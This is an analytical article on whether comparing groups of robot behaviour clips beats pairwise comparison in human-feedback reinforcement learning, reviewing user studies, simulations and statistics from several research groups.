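The three models can also agree about a group whose clips are not equally good. If a group contains one hop and one fall, all three may confidently predict that the hop is better. Their predictions then barely differ, so v_intra is low. The clustering should keep such clips apart, and if it fails, the person has to notice and edit the group.

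More reward models would give a better measure of uncertainty but take more computation. Kompatscher and colleagues used three small networks, each with two layers of 64 neurons. In their simulations, they limited suggested groups to eight clips because larger groups could be too hard for a real person to compare.

### Where the design reaches its limits

Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 behaviours per round, as practical advice rather than a threshold they measured. A chart with 200 clips is hard to use because each segment of the inner ring covers less than two degrees of the circle, and watching every one-second clip in turn would take more than three minutes.

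CLRVis can show ten times as many items because a person can take in a still image much faster than a clip and needs to check only some of the points. It also shows an image as soon as the mouse reaches a point. In the 2025 interface, a segment looks like any other until the person selects it. One participant in the user study suggested adding a preview of the clip under the mouse, and the researchers propose adding a few representative clips for each group.

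A harder problem is that similar movements do not always have similar value. Until the last few frames, a robot that stumbles and recovers may move almost exactly like one that stumbles and falls. Time warping adds up differences over the whole clip, so the tree may group the two together even if the user cares only about the ending. Conversely, if the user only wants the robot to move forward, a hop and a crawl might be equally good, but the tree will probably place them far apart. This is a smaller problem, because the user can still add both to the same group by hand.

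The approach also needs a useful measure of distance between behaviours. Joint angles provide one for simulated robots, but Kompatscher and colleagues doubt that their chart would scale to language models, whose outputs can differ along thousands of dimensions.

Finally, comparing groups takes practice and attention. Users must explore the chart, check the groups and keep track of what they have compared, whereas in a pairwise interface they only watch two clips and choose. Kompatscher and colleagues warn that careless users can also produce bad data faster, since one wrong verdict can add several wrong pairs.

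## What happened when people tried both methods?

Comparing groups takes more effort per question than comparing two clips, so testing whether it saves time requires a trial with people. Kompatscher and colleagues had ten people each train the Hopper twice to move forward, once with the groupwise interface and once with ordinary pairwise comparison. In the same amount of time, participants produced 86.7% more preferences with the groupwise interface, and a slightly smaller share of them were wrong. The trained policies were also better on average, but with only ten people this could easily be luck.

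### How the study worked

All ten participants used reinforcement learning in their daily work and had at least a year's experience with it, 2.5 years on average. Eight already knew about learning from human feedback. The researchers told them to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre, defined as the joint closest to its pointed end, moved further to the right. Moving left counted as worse than not moving at all. If two clips were roughly tied, participants were to prefer the one with the higher centre.

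Each person first had 30 minutes of training, with a ten-minute tutorial on both tools followed by free practice. They then did seven rounds with each tool. In each round they answered questions for three minutes, then waited about two minutes while the system retrained its models and produced new clips. The session with each tool lasted about 35 minutes, including 21 minutes of judging. The visit ended with a questionnaire and an interview.

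Because everyone used both tools, a quick or careful person would improve the results of both. The researchers also varied which tool came first, so that practice and tiredness would not always favour the same one. In their preprint, Kompatscher and colleagues list the pairwise session as the first and the groupwise session as the second, but they report there too that they balanced the order, so the list probably doesn't show the order everyone followed. The user study's results are the same in the preprint and the journal article.

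The researchers told people using the groupwise tool to follow the system's suggestions two-thirds of the time, so their choice of questions was not completely free. They mostly followed this instruction, finding their own comparisons in the exploration view about a third of the time.

### More preferences in the same time

| Participant | Preferences, pairwise | Preferences, groupwise | Change |
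|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 192 | 417 | +117% |
| E2 | 138 | 345 | +150% |
| E3 | 225 | 277 | +23% |
| E4 | 165 | 261 | +58% |
| E5 | 226 | 327 | +45% |
| E6 | 198 | 520 | +163% |
| E7 | 210 | 348 | +66% |
| E8 | 235 | 226 | −4% |
| E9 | 202 | 584 | +189% |
| E10 | 248 | 502 | +102% |
| Average | 203.9 | 380.7 | +86.7% |

Nine of the ten people produced more preferences with the groupwise tool. Kompatscher and colleagues report no significance test, but a paired t-test on their counts gives t = 4.5 and p of about 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the gain is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 130%.

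People's counts also varied far more with the groupwise tool, ranging from 226 to 584, compared with 138 to 248 for the pairwise tool. Anyone can answer pairwise questions at a fairly steady pace, but a person's output with the groupwise tool depends on how large the groups are and how long they spend checking them.

The error rate was 12.8% with pairwise comparison and 10.8% with groupwise comparison. Applying these rates to the average counts gives about 178 correct preferences per person with the pairwise tool and 340 with the groupwise tool, or 8.5 and 16.2 a minute. Groupwise comparison therefore produced about 91% more correct preferences per minute, a slightly larger gain than for all preferences. Wrong preferences also rose, from about 26 to 41 per person, because the total number of preferences grew faster than the error rate fell.

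The difference in error rates could be due to chance. If the percentages apply to everyone's preferences combined, about 260 of 2,039 pairwise preferences were wrong, compared with about 410 of 3,807 groupwise ones. If all of these were independent judgements, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in 40. But groupwise preferences derived from the same verdict tend to be right or wrong together. If they came in sets of five that were always all right or all wrong, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in seven.

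Some of the recorded errors may not be errors of judgement. Participants followed the rule about the robot's centre, while the researchers counted errors using the task's reward formula. If the rule and the formula ranked a pair differently, a person using either tool could follow the instructions perfectly and still be marked wrong.

### Better policies on average

The policies trained with the groupwise tool had an average return of 1,043, about 61% higher than the 648 for the pairwise tool. For seven of the ten people, the groupwise policy was better. The four best policies in the study also came from the groupwise tool, and the top one had a return of over 2,500.

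Kompatscher and colleagues say their sample was too small for them to claim statistical significance. Seven wins out of ten is weak evidence by itself, since ten tosses of a fair coin give seven or more heads 17% of the time. Each person also trained only one policy per tool, and reinforcement learning can give quite different results from one run to the next, even with the same feedback.

The groupwise average depends heavily on the best session. Without that session, it would be at most about 880, still above 648. The participant in that session, E7, also trained the second-best pairwise policy, so part of the high score is probably due to the person rather than the tool.

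E7 reached the top score with 348 groupwise preferences, fewer than the average of 381. Only E8 gave fewer preferences with the groupwise tool than with the pairwise one, so at least two of the three people whose policies did not improve gave more and still ended up with a worse policy. Kompatscher and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each person's way of working suited the interface, and conclude that using it takes skill and effort.

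*Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, a news article from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, reports that the simulated robots performed "up to 60% better", though it also mentions the limited number of test subjects. The 60% is roughly the difference between the two averages, not the maximum, and individual results ranged from worse than pairwise to much better. The 69.34% improvement in the journal article's abstract comes from simulated decision-makers, not from these ten people.

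### What the participants thought

The ten participants rated the groupwise tool higher for efficiency and usefulness on a five-point scale, and the pairwise tool higher for ease of use. Nine said the groupwise tool gave them more control. All ten liked the information it provided, while seven were negative about the information in the pairwise tool and three were neutral. One called pairwise comparison boring and repetitive.

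The complaints about the groupwise tool concerned mental effort. One participant said it took several rounds to get used to. Participant E7 found that it allowed more comparisons at once and a better choice of videos, but was also "more cognitively demanding".

People's sense of efficiency did not always match their output. E1 was the only participant who called the groupwise tool inefficient, preferring the simplicity of a tool with only three options, yet E1 produced more than twice as many preferences with the groupwise tool as with the pairwise one. E8 considered the groupwise tool efficient but produced slightly fewer preferences with it. E1 may have been thinking about the effort or time each answer took, while the count depends on how many pairs the system gets from each answer.

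The ratings should carry less weight than the counts, because participants could see which tool was the new one and a researcher watched every session, which may have encouraged favourable answers. Participants were also specialists who knew how preferences train a reward model, which could have helped them choose useful comparisons. A doctor or game designer might need longer to learn the tool.

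### How many judgements did people make?

With the pairwise tool, each preference is one verdict, so people gave 204 verdicts, or one every 6.2 seconds. The 381 groupwise preferences are pairs derived from verdicts on groups, and the published results do not include the number of those verdicts. Under the max(m, n) rule, each verdict produces as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group. If the larger group had four clips on average, the 381 pairs would come from about 95 verdicts, or one every 13 seconds.

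If the larger group averaged more than 1.87 clips, people must have made fewer judgements with the groupwise tool than with the pairwise tool. The average probably was that high, since the tool is meant for comparing groups. So the 86.7% gain most likely came from the system getting more training pairs out of each judgement, while people made fewer judgements.

This can still save effort. If someone recognises in 13 seconds that four hops are better than four falls, the resulting pairs are correct, and the person did not have to answer four separate questions. But 87% more derived pairs does not mean 87% more information. How much the extra pairs help has to be judged from the trained policies, and those results are too uncertain to settle the question.

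In the preprint, Kompatscher and colleagues offer to share the user-study data with other researchers, who could probably count the verdicts from it. They could then use the number of verdicts, the size of each group and the edits people made to calculate how long a group judgement takes and how that time grows with the number of clips.

### Which part of the tool made the difference?

The two tools differed in much more than the number of clips people compared at once. With the pairwise tool, people judged whatever two clips the system showed them. The groupwise tool showed them an overview of all the clips and a history of earlier comparisons, and let them choose what to compare and move clips between groups. Any of these features may have improved the policies.

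For example, a person using the groupwise tool might notice that every comparison so far involved a robot falling over, and look for clips in which it crawls or hops. The benefit would then come from the overview and the history, and a pairwise tool with the same chart might provide it too, one pair at a time. Participants' comments suggest that this benefit mattered to them. One found it useful to see earlier preferences and where the clips came from, and E7 mentioned choosing better videos.

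The increase in the number of preferences almost certainly comes from deriving several pairs from one verdict, since an overview does not create additional pairs and exploring it takes time away from answering. Ready-made groups and system suggestions must also have helped people reach each verdict quickly.

Separating these effects would take at least two more versions of the interface. One would let people explore the chart but compare only two clips at a time. The other would show people groups chosen by the system, without the chart. Kompatscher and colleagues tested groupwise comparison without exploration, but only with simulated decision-makers.

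### Was the pairwise baseline slow?

The researchers also used the groupwise interface themselves to teach three behaviours that have no reward formula. Half-Cheetah learned to stand up and sit, Walker learned to do the splits, and Hopper learned a double backflip. The time for each behaviour includes exploring the chart, selecting groups and comparing them. The researchers did not repeat these demonstrations with pairwise comparisons, but their speed can be compared with that of the ten participants and of the people who answered pairwise questions for Christiano and colleagues in 2017.

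| Who and what | Question | Preferences | Minutes | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 contractors | Pairwise | varied | varied | 12–20 |
| 2017 researchers, Hopper backflip | Pairwise | 900 | under 60 | over 15 |
| Ten participants, Hopper | Pairwise | 204 | 21 | 9.7 |
| Ten participants, Hopper | Groupwise | 381 | 21 | 18.1 |
| 2025 researchers, Half-Cheetah | Groupwise | 601 | about 35 | 17 |
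| 2025 researchers, Walker | Groupwise | 616 | 40 | 15 |
| 2025 researchers, Hopper double backflip | Groupwise | 1,032 | 34 | 30 |

Of the three demonstrations, only the double backflip was clearly faster than the pairwise work of 2017. The other two fall within the contractors' range, even though the interface's designers were using it themselves and each of their judgements could produce several preferences. The ten participants using the groupwise tool averaged 18.1 a minute, which is also within that range.

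The participants answered pairwise questions more slowly than the contractors, taking about six seconds per question rather than three to five. A faster baseline would reduce or even reverse the gain from groupwise comparison. At 15 answers a minute, a person would give 315 pairwise preferences in 21 minutes, and the 381 from groupwise comparison would be an improvement of only 21%. At 20 a minute, pairwise comparison would produce 420, more than groupwise comparison.

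The user study's result still holds, because comparing the same people on the same task with both tools is much more reliable than comparing rates from different studies with different clips, instructions and software. The contractors may have become quicker through long practice, and the ten participants might also have become quicker with both tools if they had continued. But the 86.7% gain was measured with people who were new to both interfaces and worked in short rounds, and it may be smaller for experienced annotators who already answer pairwise questions quickly.

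The demonstrations are better evidence that the interface can teach complex movements at all, though this evidence is only a video of each result.

### The earlier figure of 71.2%

A master's thesis at Aalto University, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Faster Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the same interface and reports 71.2% more preferences in the same human time, a lower error rate and a better policy. Two of its advisers, Danqing Shi and Giovanna Varni, are also authors of the journal article.

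The relationship between the two figures is unclear. The thesis abstract mentions a controlled user study but does not give the number of participants or the length of the sessions. The 71.2% could come from an earlier group of people, from some of the same ten, or from a different way of averaging the same data. Until that is known, the 71.2% should not count as a second study that confirms the first. Both figures are well inside the confidence interval of 44% to 130%, so the difference between them needs no special explanation.

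### A second test, with groups of robot recordings

Hwang and colleagues also tested both kinds of question on people, using the house-searching robot from *Promptable Behaviors*. The robot has five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, inspecting objects and staying safe. The person's answers are used to find the right mix of weights for these objectives, with the weights adding up to 1. Each group verdict rules out some mixes, so there are no derived pairs to count.

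To simplify, suppose there are three objectives: time, exploration and safety. Someone who doesn't want to wake a sleeping child might want a mix of weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.7, while someone late for a meeting might want 1, 0 and 0. If the first person prefers a careful group of recordings to a hasty one, the system discards every mix that favours time over safety, including 1, 0 and 0. The next question might divide the remaining mixes by how much they favour exploration. After the last answer, the system picks the remaining mix that best explains all the answers.

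A wrong answer could discard the mix the person wants, so Hwang and colleagues calculated how large the groups should be to make this unlikely. In their example, a group must win more than two-thirds of the matches between its recordings and the other group's. Under their assumptions, a person gets a single match wrong at most about 33% of the time. With five matches, a group needs at least four wins, and the chance that the wrong group gets them is below 5%. The error rate is this low partly because the method leaves close cases undecided. If people did err on 33% of matches, about half of all questions would end without a winner.

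People gave feedback for five household scenarios, such as finding an object quickly before a meeting or quietly at midnight. Hwang and colleagues call them "real human users" but don't say in the main paper how many took part. Each type of question used 100 recordings, divided into 50 pairs, 25 questions comparing two groups of two, or ten questions comparing two groups of five.

In the evaluation, participants read a scenario and watched two new recordings, one made with the weights inferred for that scenario and one with the weights inferred for a different scenario. The win rate is the share of cases in which they preferred the recording made for the scenario they had read. Guessing would give a win rate of 0.5.

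| Question | Answers needed | Similarity to experts' weights | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recording against one | 50 | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| Two against two | 25 | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| Five against five | 10 | 0.862 | 0.588 |

Hwang and colleagues summarise this by calling group comparison 17.8% more effective. The figure comes from the ratio of the two win rates for groups of two, 0.650 to 0.552, which differ by about ten percentage points. It measures how well the resulting behaviour suited the scenario, not how long people took or how many preferences they gave. Hwang and colleagues report no margin of error, and the five scenarios give only 20 combinations of a scenario and a rival to test.

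A single written instruction, which ChatGPT converted into weights, had a win rate of 0.600. That is better than ten comparisons between groups of five and close to the best group result, and it took much less human effort. People who can describe what they want may not need to compare recordings.

Groups had a larger advantage in the similarity scores, which measure how closely the inferred weights match the proportions chosen by human experts, with 1 as a perfect match. Pairwise comparison needed 500 answers to reach 0.897, while 25 answers about groups of two reached 0.935.

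The way the system processed the pairwise answers may explain part of this gap. Hwang and colleagues also measured how unevenly each method distributed the weights, using a version of the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. Pairwise comparison scored 0.800 for every number of answers they tried. On the ordinary Gini index, that is the maximum for five objectives, reached only when one objective has all the weight. Suppose the experts give 0.6 to one objective and 0.1 to each of the others. Putting all the weight on the right objective would then give a similarity of 0.95, and putting it all on a wrong one would give 0.16. A score of 0.358 suggests that the pairwise method usually chose the wrong objective. A procedure that kept the weights more balanced might have done better with the same 50 answers.

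Hwang and colleagues did not record how long people took. Participants had to watch 100 recordings whichever question they answered, so any time saved would have to come from making 25 or 10 decisions instead of 50.

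## In simulation, do more preferences or better-chosen ones improve the policy?

The user study could not show why the groupwise tool did better. Kompatscher and colleagues also ran simulations, where they could change one thing at a time and repeat every run. They replaced the person with a simulated decision-maker that used the task's true reward to answer. When the system chose the groups, the agents beat those trained on pairwise comparisons only if the groups supplied more training pairs. When the decision-maker chose the groups, the resulting agents had the highest average even with the same number of pairs. But it chose them using the true reward, which a person can't see.

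That simulation also ignores how long a person would take to answer. Zhang and colleagues did count time in their earlier experiments with CLRVis, the cluster-ranking map, and found large savings on two simple tasks but none on a third.

### Three simulated decision-makers

The three decision-makers in the 2025 simulation choose their questions differently:

- **Pairwise:** it follows the 2017 rule and compares the two clips on which the reward models disagree most.
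- **Groupwise:** it compares the two groups with the highest suggestion score, with at most eight clips in each.
- **Interactive groupwise:** it stands in for a person who explores the chart. It looks up the average true return of each group and chooses comparisons that run evenly from the worst behaviours to the best.

Each one adds noise to the true rewards and picks the higher result. The two groupwise ones compare averages and skip groups that overlap too much.

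Suppose the groups in one round show a robot lying still, crawling, standing and hopping, with average rewards of 0, 10, 20 and 30. The interactive decision-maker might compare lying with crawling, then crawling with standing, then standing with hopping, so the reward model would learn every step towards the goal. The groupwise decision-maker doesn't plan a sequence like this, because it chooses comparisons only by how much the reward models disagree.

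Each decision-maker trained agents in six environments. Hopper had to hop forward, Half-Cheetah and Walker had to run, and Reacher had to touch a target in a random position. In the two simplest tasks, MountainCar had to drive a car to a finish line and GridWorld had to move an agent to a goal. Each decision-maker did five runs per environment, each with a different random seed, for a total of 90 policies.

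### Higher returns, with large differences between runs

The table gives the average return of the five policies in each environment, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. A higher return is better, including in Reacher, where returns are negative. The environments use different scales, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Environment | Pairwise | Groupwise | Interactive groupwise |
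|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 ± 471 | 1,754 ± 851 | 2,053 ± 443 |
| Half-Cheetah | 579 ± 195 | 1,372 ± 799 | 1,269 ± 1,583 |
| Walker | 92 ± 155 | 118 ± 268 | 603 ± 642 |
| Reacher | −280 ± 110 | −239 ± 78 | −202 ± 49 |
| MountainCar | 18,059 ± 389 | 18,363 ± 263 | 18,259 ± 261 |
| GridWorld | 762 ± 85 | 712 ± 23 | 770 ± 31 |
| Average number of preferences | 400 | 1,209 | 690 |

The interactive decision-maker beat the pairwise one in all six environments. If the two were equally good, one or the other would win all six about 3% of the time. The groupwise decision-maker beat the pairwise one in five environments by these figures, although the number given in the article's text is four.

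Some of the wins are tiny. In GridWorld, the interactive decision-maker led by 8 points, far less than the usual difference between two runs. Its lead over pairwise comparison is significant on its own at the usual 5% level only in Hopper, where it was 68%, close to the 61% that people achieved on the same robot in the user study.

The averages for the two hardest tasks, Half-Cheetah and Walker, do not describe a typical run well. The interactive results have standard deviations larger than their means, so some policies did very well while others barely learned the task. The ranking can also depend on when training stops. In Half-Cheetah, the interactive average peaked before one million steps, and the groupwise average took six million steps to overtake it.

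Kompatscher and colleagues trained these agents with 400 comparisons, so the groupwise decision-maker's 1,209 preferences work out to about three derived pairs per comparison. The interactive decision-maker produced fewer because it often compared groups of similar quality and had to skip them.

The interactive decision-maker had 690 training pairs on average, 73% more than the 400 for the pairwise one, as well as better-chosen questions. The article describes the two counts as roughly the same because the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.31). That result doesn't show that the counts were equal, since the test missed the difference because the interactive count varied widely from run to run.

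### What does "69.34% higher" mean?

The article's abstract states that the interactive approach increased final rewards by 69.34%, but the table does not show a consistent gain of that size. The increase was about 1% in MountainCar and GridWorld, 68% in Hopper, 119% in Half-Cheetah and 555% in Walker. A percentage increase has no clear meaning for Reacher because its returns are negative.

To combine environments with such different scales, Kompatscher and colleagues normalised the returns by their interquartile range, so that a run at the 25th percentile scores 0 and a run at the 75th scores 1. For example, if those percentiles were 1,200 and 2,200, a return of 1,900 would score 0.7 and a return of 1,000 would score −0.2.

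The percentages are probably differences on this scale. Kompatscher and colleagues report in their preprint that groupwise comparison was 41.3% above pairwise, and interactive comparison 28.04% above groupwise. These add up to exactly 69.34%. If they were ordinary percentage increases, they would compound to 81%.

On this reading, "69.34% higher" means that the average interactive run was 0.69 interquartile ranges above the average pairwise run. A rough check using the means and standard deviations in the table gives a similar gap, about 0.56, if the returns in each environment follow a bell curve.

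This is an inference, because the article does not spell out the calculation. The three percentages would also be consistent if the researchers had divided every gap by the average pairwise score. Even then, 69.34% would not be an increase in return, because the normalised scale sets zero at the 25th percentile.

The significance tests compare methods on normalised scores pooled across all environments. The p-values match a test with 30 runs per method. The intervals below are calculated from the published gaps and t values, assuming the gaps are differences on the normalised scale.

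| Comparison | Gap | t | p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groupwise against pairwise | 0.41 | 1.64 | 0.107 | −0.09 to 0.92 |
| Interactive against pairwise | 0.69 | 2.68 | 0.009 | 0.18 to 1.21 |
| Interactive against groupwise | 0.28 | 1.15 | 0.256 | −0.21 to 0.77 |

Only the gap between interactive and pairwise comparison is statistically significant, and would remain so after a standard correction for running three tests. Its size is much less certain, as the interval ranges from a small advantage to a very large one. The groupwise decision-maker may have been better than the pairwise one, but 30 runs each were not enough to establish this.

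### The same number of preferences for everyone

In the main simulation, the better methods also produced more preferences, so quantity alone could explain their success. Kompatscher and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment using the same number of preferences for each method, again with five runs per method in each environment.

| Decision-maker | Average normalised score | Standard deviation |
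|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.582 | 0.780 |
| Groupwise | −0.003 | 1.238 |
| Interactive groupwise | 0.920 | 0.650 |

The groupwise decision-maker fell from second place to last, significantly below the pairwise one (p = 0.035). Its data was therefore worse per pair, and any advantage it had in the main simulation came from the number of training pairs.

One likely reason is that the groupwise pairs came from far fewer judgements. If every decision-maker was limited to 400 preferences and each group verdict produced about three, the groupwise decision-maker gave only about 133 verdicts, while the pairwise one gave 400. A group verdict contains at most one bit of information, the same as a pairwise verdict, so the groupwise reward models would have learned from at most a third as much information.

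This puts groups at a disadvantage in the test. Kompatscher and colleagues call the test unrealistic because the main reason to compare groups is to collect more preferences. Even so, it supports the earlier warning against judging a method by the number of pairs it derives.

The interactive decision-maker still ranked first. It was clearly better than the groupwise one (p = 0.0008), although both produced the same number of pairs from groups. The main difference was how they chose their questions, so this result is the strongest evidence in the simulation that the choice of questions matters. The interactive decision-maker's lead over pairwise comparison was smaller, at 0.34, and not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

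The scores in this table are not comparable with those from the main simulation. The normalised scale depends on which runs the researchers include, so a score of 0.5 may represent different returns in the two experiments. Readers can rely only on the order of the methods and the gaps between them within each experiment.

### An advantage no person has

The interactive decision-maker had access to the true average return of every group before it chose which groups to compare. As the article describes the procedure, noise affected its answers but not its choice of groups. It could therefore spread its comparisons evenly from the worst groups to the best.

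A person looking at the chart has a rougher idea. They have to open groups one by one and may overlook a group that would have filled a gap between two others. They may also not want to spread their questions evenly. Participants in the user study followed the system's suggestions most of the time, so their sessions mixed the groupwise and interactive conditions.

The simulated result is best read as an estimate of what good questions could achieve if someone knew how to choose them. People might come fairly close to this on tasks where quality is easy to see, such as moving forward. On a task where two behaviours look alike but differ in value, the simulation probably exaggerates the benefit of exploring.

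The design also lacks a fourth decision-maker that compares single pairs but chooses them using the true reward. The interactive decision-maker differed from the pairwise one both in comparing groups and in using the true reward to choose its questions. If a pairwise decision-maker that also used the true reward did equally well, the groups would have contributed only extra pairs. The pairwise baseline may also have been weak in some environments, since Christiano and colleagues had found that choosing pairs by disagreement could make results worse.

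### What would these questions cost in human time?

The simulation assumes that every comparison takes the same effort, whether it involves two clips or sixteen. It also counts no effort for exploring the chart or for questions that the decision-maker skips. A person would have to spend time on all of these.

At the user study's average rates of 9.7 pairwise and 18.1 groupwise preferences a minute, a person would need about 41 minutes for the 400 pairwise preferences and 38 minutes for the 690 interactive ones. The main simulation may therefore have compared these two methods at nearly equal labelling time, though not by design. The 1,209 groupwise preferences would take about 67 minutes, so that method's higher returns would have required considerably more time.

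These estimates depend on the speed of the pairwise baseline. At 15 answers a minute, which is within the range of the 2017 contractors, the 400 pairwise preferences would take only 27 minutes. The participants could also rely on suggestions for most of the session. A person who chose every comparison, as the interactive decision-maker did, might be slower.

### The CLRVis experiments

To account for human time, Zhang and colleagues measured how well an agent performed after a given number of seconds of feedback, once with cluster rankings and once with pairwise comparisons of single images. The tasks were Reacher with a fixed target, Half-Cheetah's headstand and Swimmer's horseshoe. They wrote a true reward for each task and used it to simulate the answers and score the agents, but hid it from training.

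The simulated pairwise judge never made a mistake and took three seconds per answer. The simulated cluster ranker worked in four steps:

1. A clustering program divided the points on the map into groups.
2. The ranker discarded clusters that were too small or whose rewards varied too much.
3. From the rest, it picked clusters whose average true rewards were evenly spaced between the lowest and the highest.
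4. It ranked them by average true reward.

The order of the averages was always correct, but some pairs derived from mixed clusters were still wrong, as they would be with a real person. The researchers set the time for each ranking by averaging a few rounds of real use of the interface, timed from when the map appeared until the person submitted the ranking.

In the first experiment, both methods received the same amount of human time in each round. CLRVis did much better on Reacher and Half-Cheetah. It had no advantage on Swimmer, where both methods quickly matched an agent trained on the true reward. CLRVis needed only one round of feedback there, which suggests the task was too easy to show a difference between them.

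In the second experiment, the researchers gave the pairwise method enough human time to reach its best performance, then checked how soon CLRVis reached the same level. They did not repeat this for Swimmer.

| Task | Pairwise | CLRVis | Speed-up | Pairwise answer time needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 3,345 s | 1,330 s | 2.5 times | 1.2 s |
| Half-Cheetah | 12,489 s | 1,800 s | 6.9 times | 0.4 s |

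For Half-Cheetah, answering questions took three and a half hours with pairwise comparisons and 30 minutes with CLRVis. The last column is calculated from the published times. At three seconds each, the pairwise judge answered about 4,160 questions, and would have had to answer each one in 0.4 seconds to finish as soon as CLRVis. No plausible error in the three-second assumption could remove an advantage that large. The result for Reacher is less secure because the judge would have needed to answer each question in 1.2 seconds, though that would still be very fast for comparing two images.

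Zhang and colleagues had expected the pairwise method to eventually catch up with CLRVis and perhaps overtake it, because the pairwise answers contained no errors. It came close but stayed slightly behind. The incorrect pairs in the cluster rankings did little harm on these tasks.

### A small check with real rankings

The cluster ranker had the same advantage as the interactive decision-maker, since it used the true reward to choose evenly spaced clusters. But Zhang and colleagues also trained agents with real human rankings on Reacher and Swimmer, with three runs per task instead of the five in the simulations. On Reacher, these agents did about as well as those trained with the simulated ranker. On Swimmer they did better, but only because one of the simulated runs went badly.

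This suggests that a person can sometimes choose useful groups by eye. The evidence comes from only two tasks, where a single image shows how good a state is because a viewer can see how far an arm is from its target. It is harder to tell from a chart of one-second clips which of two groups of hops is slightly better.

The researchers did not run this check on Half-Cheetah because it would have taken too much human time, so the evidence for the largest speed-up comes entirely from simulated rankings. No real person answered the pairwise questions on any of the three tasks.

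### Which assumptions favour which method?

Several choices in the CLRVis experiments favoured pairwise comparison. The simulated judge for pairwise comparison made no errors, unlike real people. Each answer was assumed to take three seconds, the fast end of the contractors' range. At five seconds, the speed-ups would rise to 4.2 for Reacher and 11.6 for Half-Cheetah. In the second experiment, the researchers also tuned the pairwise method's settings, such as the number of questions per round.

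Other choices favoured CLRVis. The ranker could see the true reward and always put its clusters in the right order. The timing came from only a few rounds of real use, which may not reflect how someone works after half an hour. The researchers also picked tasks that suit still images and limited the pairwise baseline to them. Christiano and colleagues had found that people compare short clips nearly as quickly as single states, and that the answers are significantly more helpful for training. The full 2017 method might therefore have learned more from each three-second answer, though the advantage would probably be smaller on tasks that depend only on a pose.

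CLRVis also saved human time partly by using more computing. In the second experiment, the pairwise method worked best with many questions per round, while CLRVis used little human time per round and could run more rounds. Its agents therefore got more simulated practice for each minute of feedback. Zhang and colleagues accept that CLRVis might need more training steps overall, because they consider computing time less valuable than human time. This is reasonable for a simulated arm, but a physical robot can't practise faster than real time.

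The speed-ups also combine the two effects that the 2025 simulation tried to separate. Each ranking produced many derived pairs, and the ranked clusters were evenly spaced from bad to good. Researchers could give the pairwise judge evenly spaced questions, or give the cluster ranker randomly chosen clusters, and measure the human time again to find out how much each effect contributed.

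## Are judgements of groups more accurate than judgements of pairs?

Judgements of groups can in theory be more accurate, because a person who misjudges one clip in a group may judge the others correctly, so the mistakes partly cancel. This requires that the person takes in every clip, that their mistakes about each clip are independent, and that the clips within a group are about equally good. Kompatscher and colleagues assumed in their simulation that people average over clips in this way. In their user study, the error rates were 10.8% with groups and 12.8% with pairs, which are much closer together than the theory predicts. Other evidence comes from studies in which people judged several translations or other items at once, but they ranked single items rather than comparing groups.

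### Why averaging should help

The argument starts from the noisy judge, who perceives each clip's true value plus an error. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and clip A is truly better than clip B by a gap d. The perceived difference is d plus A's error minus B's. When errors are independent their variances add, so the perceived difference has a standard deviation of σ√2. The person picks the wrong clip when the errors outweigh the gap:

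P(wrong) = Φ(−d / (σ√2))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the gap equals the noise (d = σ), the result is Φ(−0.71), or 24%.

Now suppose the person compares m clips with n clips, and every clip in the first group is truly better by d than every clip in the second. Averaging m independent errors divides their variance by m, which gives

P(wrong) = Φ(−d / (σ√(1/m + 1/n)))

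With four clips in each group and the same gap, this probability is Φ(−1.41), or 8%. It is 16% with groups of two and 2% with groups of eight. Uneven groups reduce the benefit. Splitting ten clips into five and five gives 6%, but splitting them into two and eight gives 10%, because the average of two clips is unreliable however many clips are in the other group.

Pairwise comparison also benefits from averaging, but this happens later, when the reward model pools the answers it receives about similar behaviours. If a person answers five separate pairwise questions about hops and falls, each with a 24% chance of error, the majority will be wrong about 9% of the time, which is close to the 8% for a single verdict on two groups of four. A group question therefore saves effort only if the person can answer it in less time than about five pairwise questions.

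### Do people judge a group by its average?

Kompatscher and colleagues built averaging into their simulation but did not test whether people do it. Someone in a hurry might watch one clip from each group, or compare only the most impressive clip from each. The table shows how each shortcut would affect a choice between two uniform groups of four, again with a gap equal to the noise.

| How the person judges | Wrong verdicts |
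|---|---|
| Averages four independent impressions per group | 8% |
| Compares the best-looking clip in each group | 16% |
| Averages, but half the error variance is shared within each group | 19% |
| Watches one clip from each group | 24% |

The third row concerns independence. The interface groups clips by similarity of movement, so a person who misreads one clip is likely to misread its neighbours in the same way. Someone who mistakes a forward stumble for the start of a hop will overrate a whole group of stumbles. If half the variance of the errors is shared like this, even very large groups can't bring the error rate below 16%. Two aims of the interface therefore conflict, because the similarity that makes a group uniform also makes the errors less independent. But some shared errors are harmless. A person who becomes stricter about everything late in a session underrates both groups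 equally, so the difference between them stays the same.

The user study allows a rough check. If all its pairwise questions had been equally hard, an error rate of 12.8% would mean that the behaviours in each pair differed by about 1.6 times the noise. If participants had averaged fully over each group, their error rate would then have fallen to about 5% with groups of two and 1% with groups of four. Their actual error rate with groups was 10.8%, far higher than either estimate.

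This doesn't prove that people fail to average. The questions varied in difficulty, and averaging helps less when most errors come from a few very close comparisons. Averaging also can't correct misclicks, or a mismatch between the participants' instructions and the reward formula used to count errors. And the 10.8% is the share of derived pairs that were wrong, some of which may come from correct judgements of mixed groups.

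### How mixed groups turn a correct verdict into wrong pairs

Suppose the average rewards of two groups differ by d, and the true rewards within each group are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5d. The difference between a random clip from the better group and one from the worse group has a mean of d and a standard deviation of 0.5d × √2, or 0.71d. The clip from the worse group has the higher reward with probability Φ(−1.41), or 8%, so even a perfect judge of groups would mislabel about 8% of the derived pairs. This error rate would be 0.2% if the standard deviation within each group were 0.25d, and 24% if it were d.

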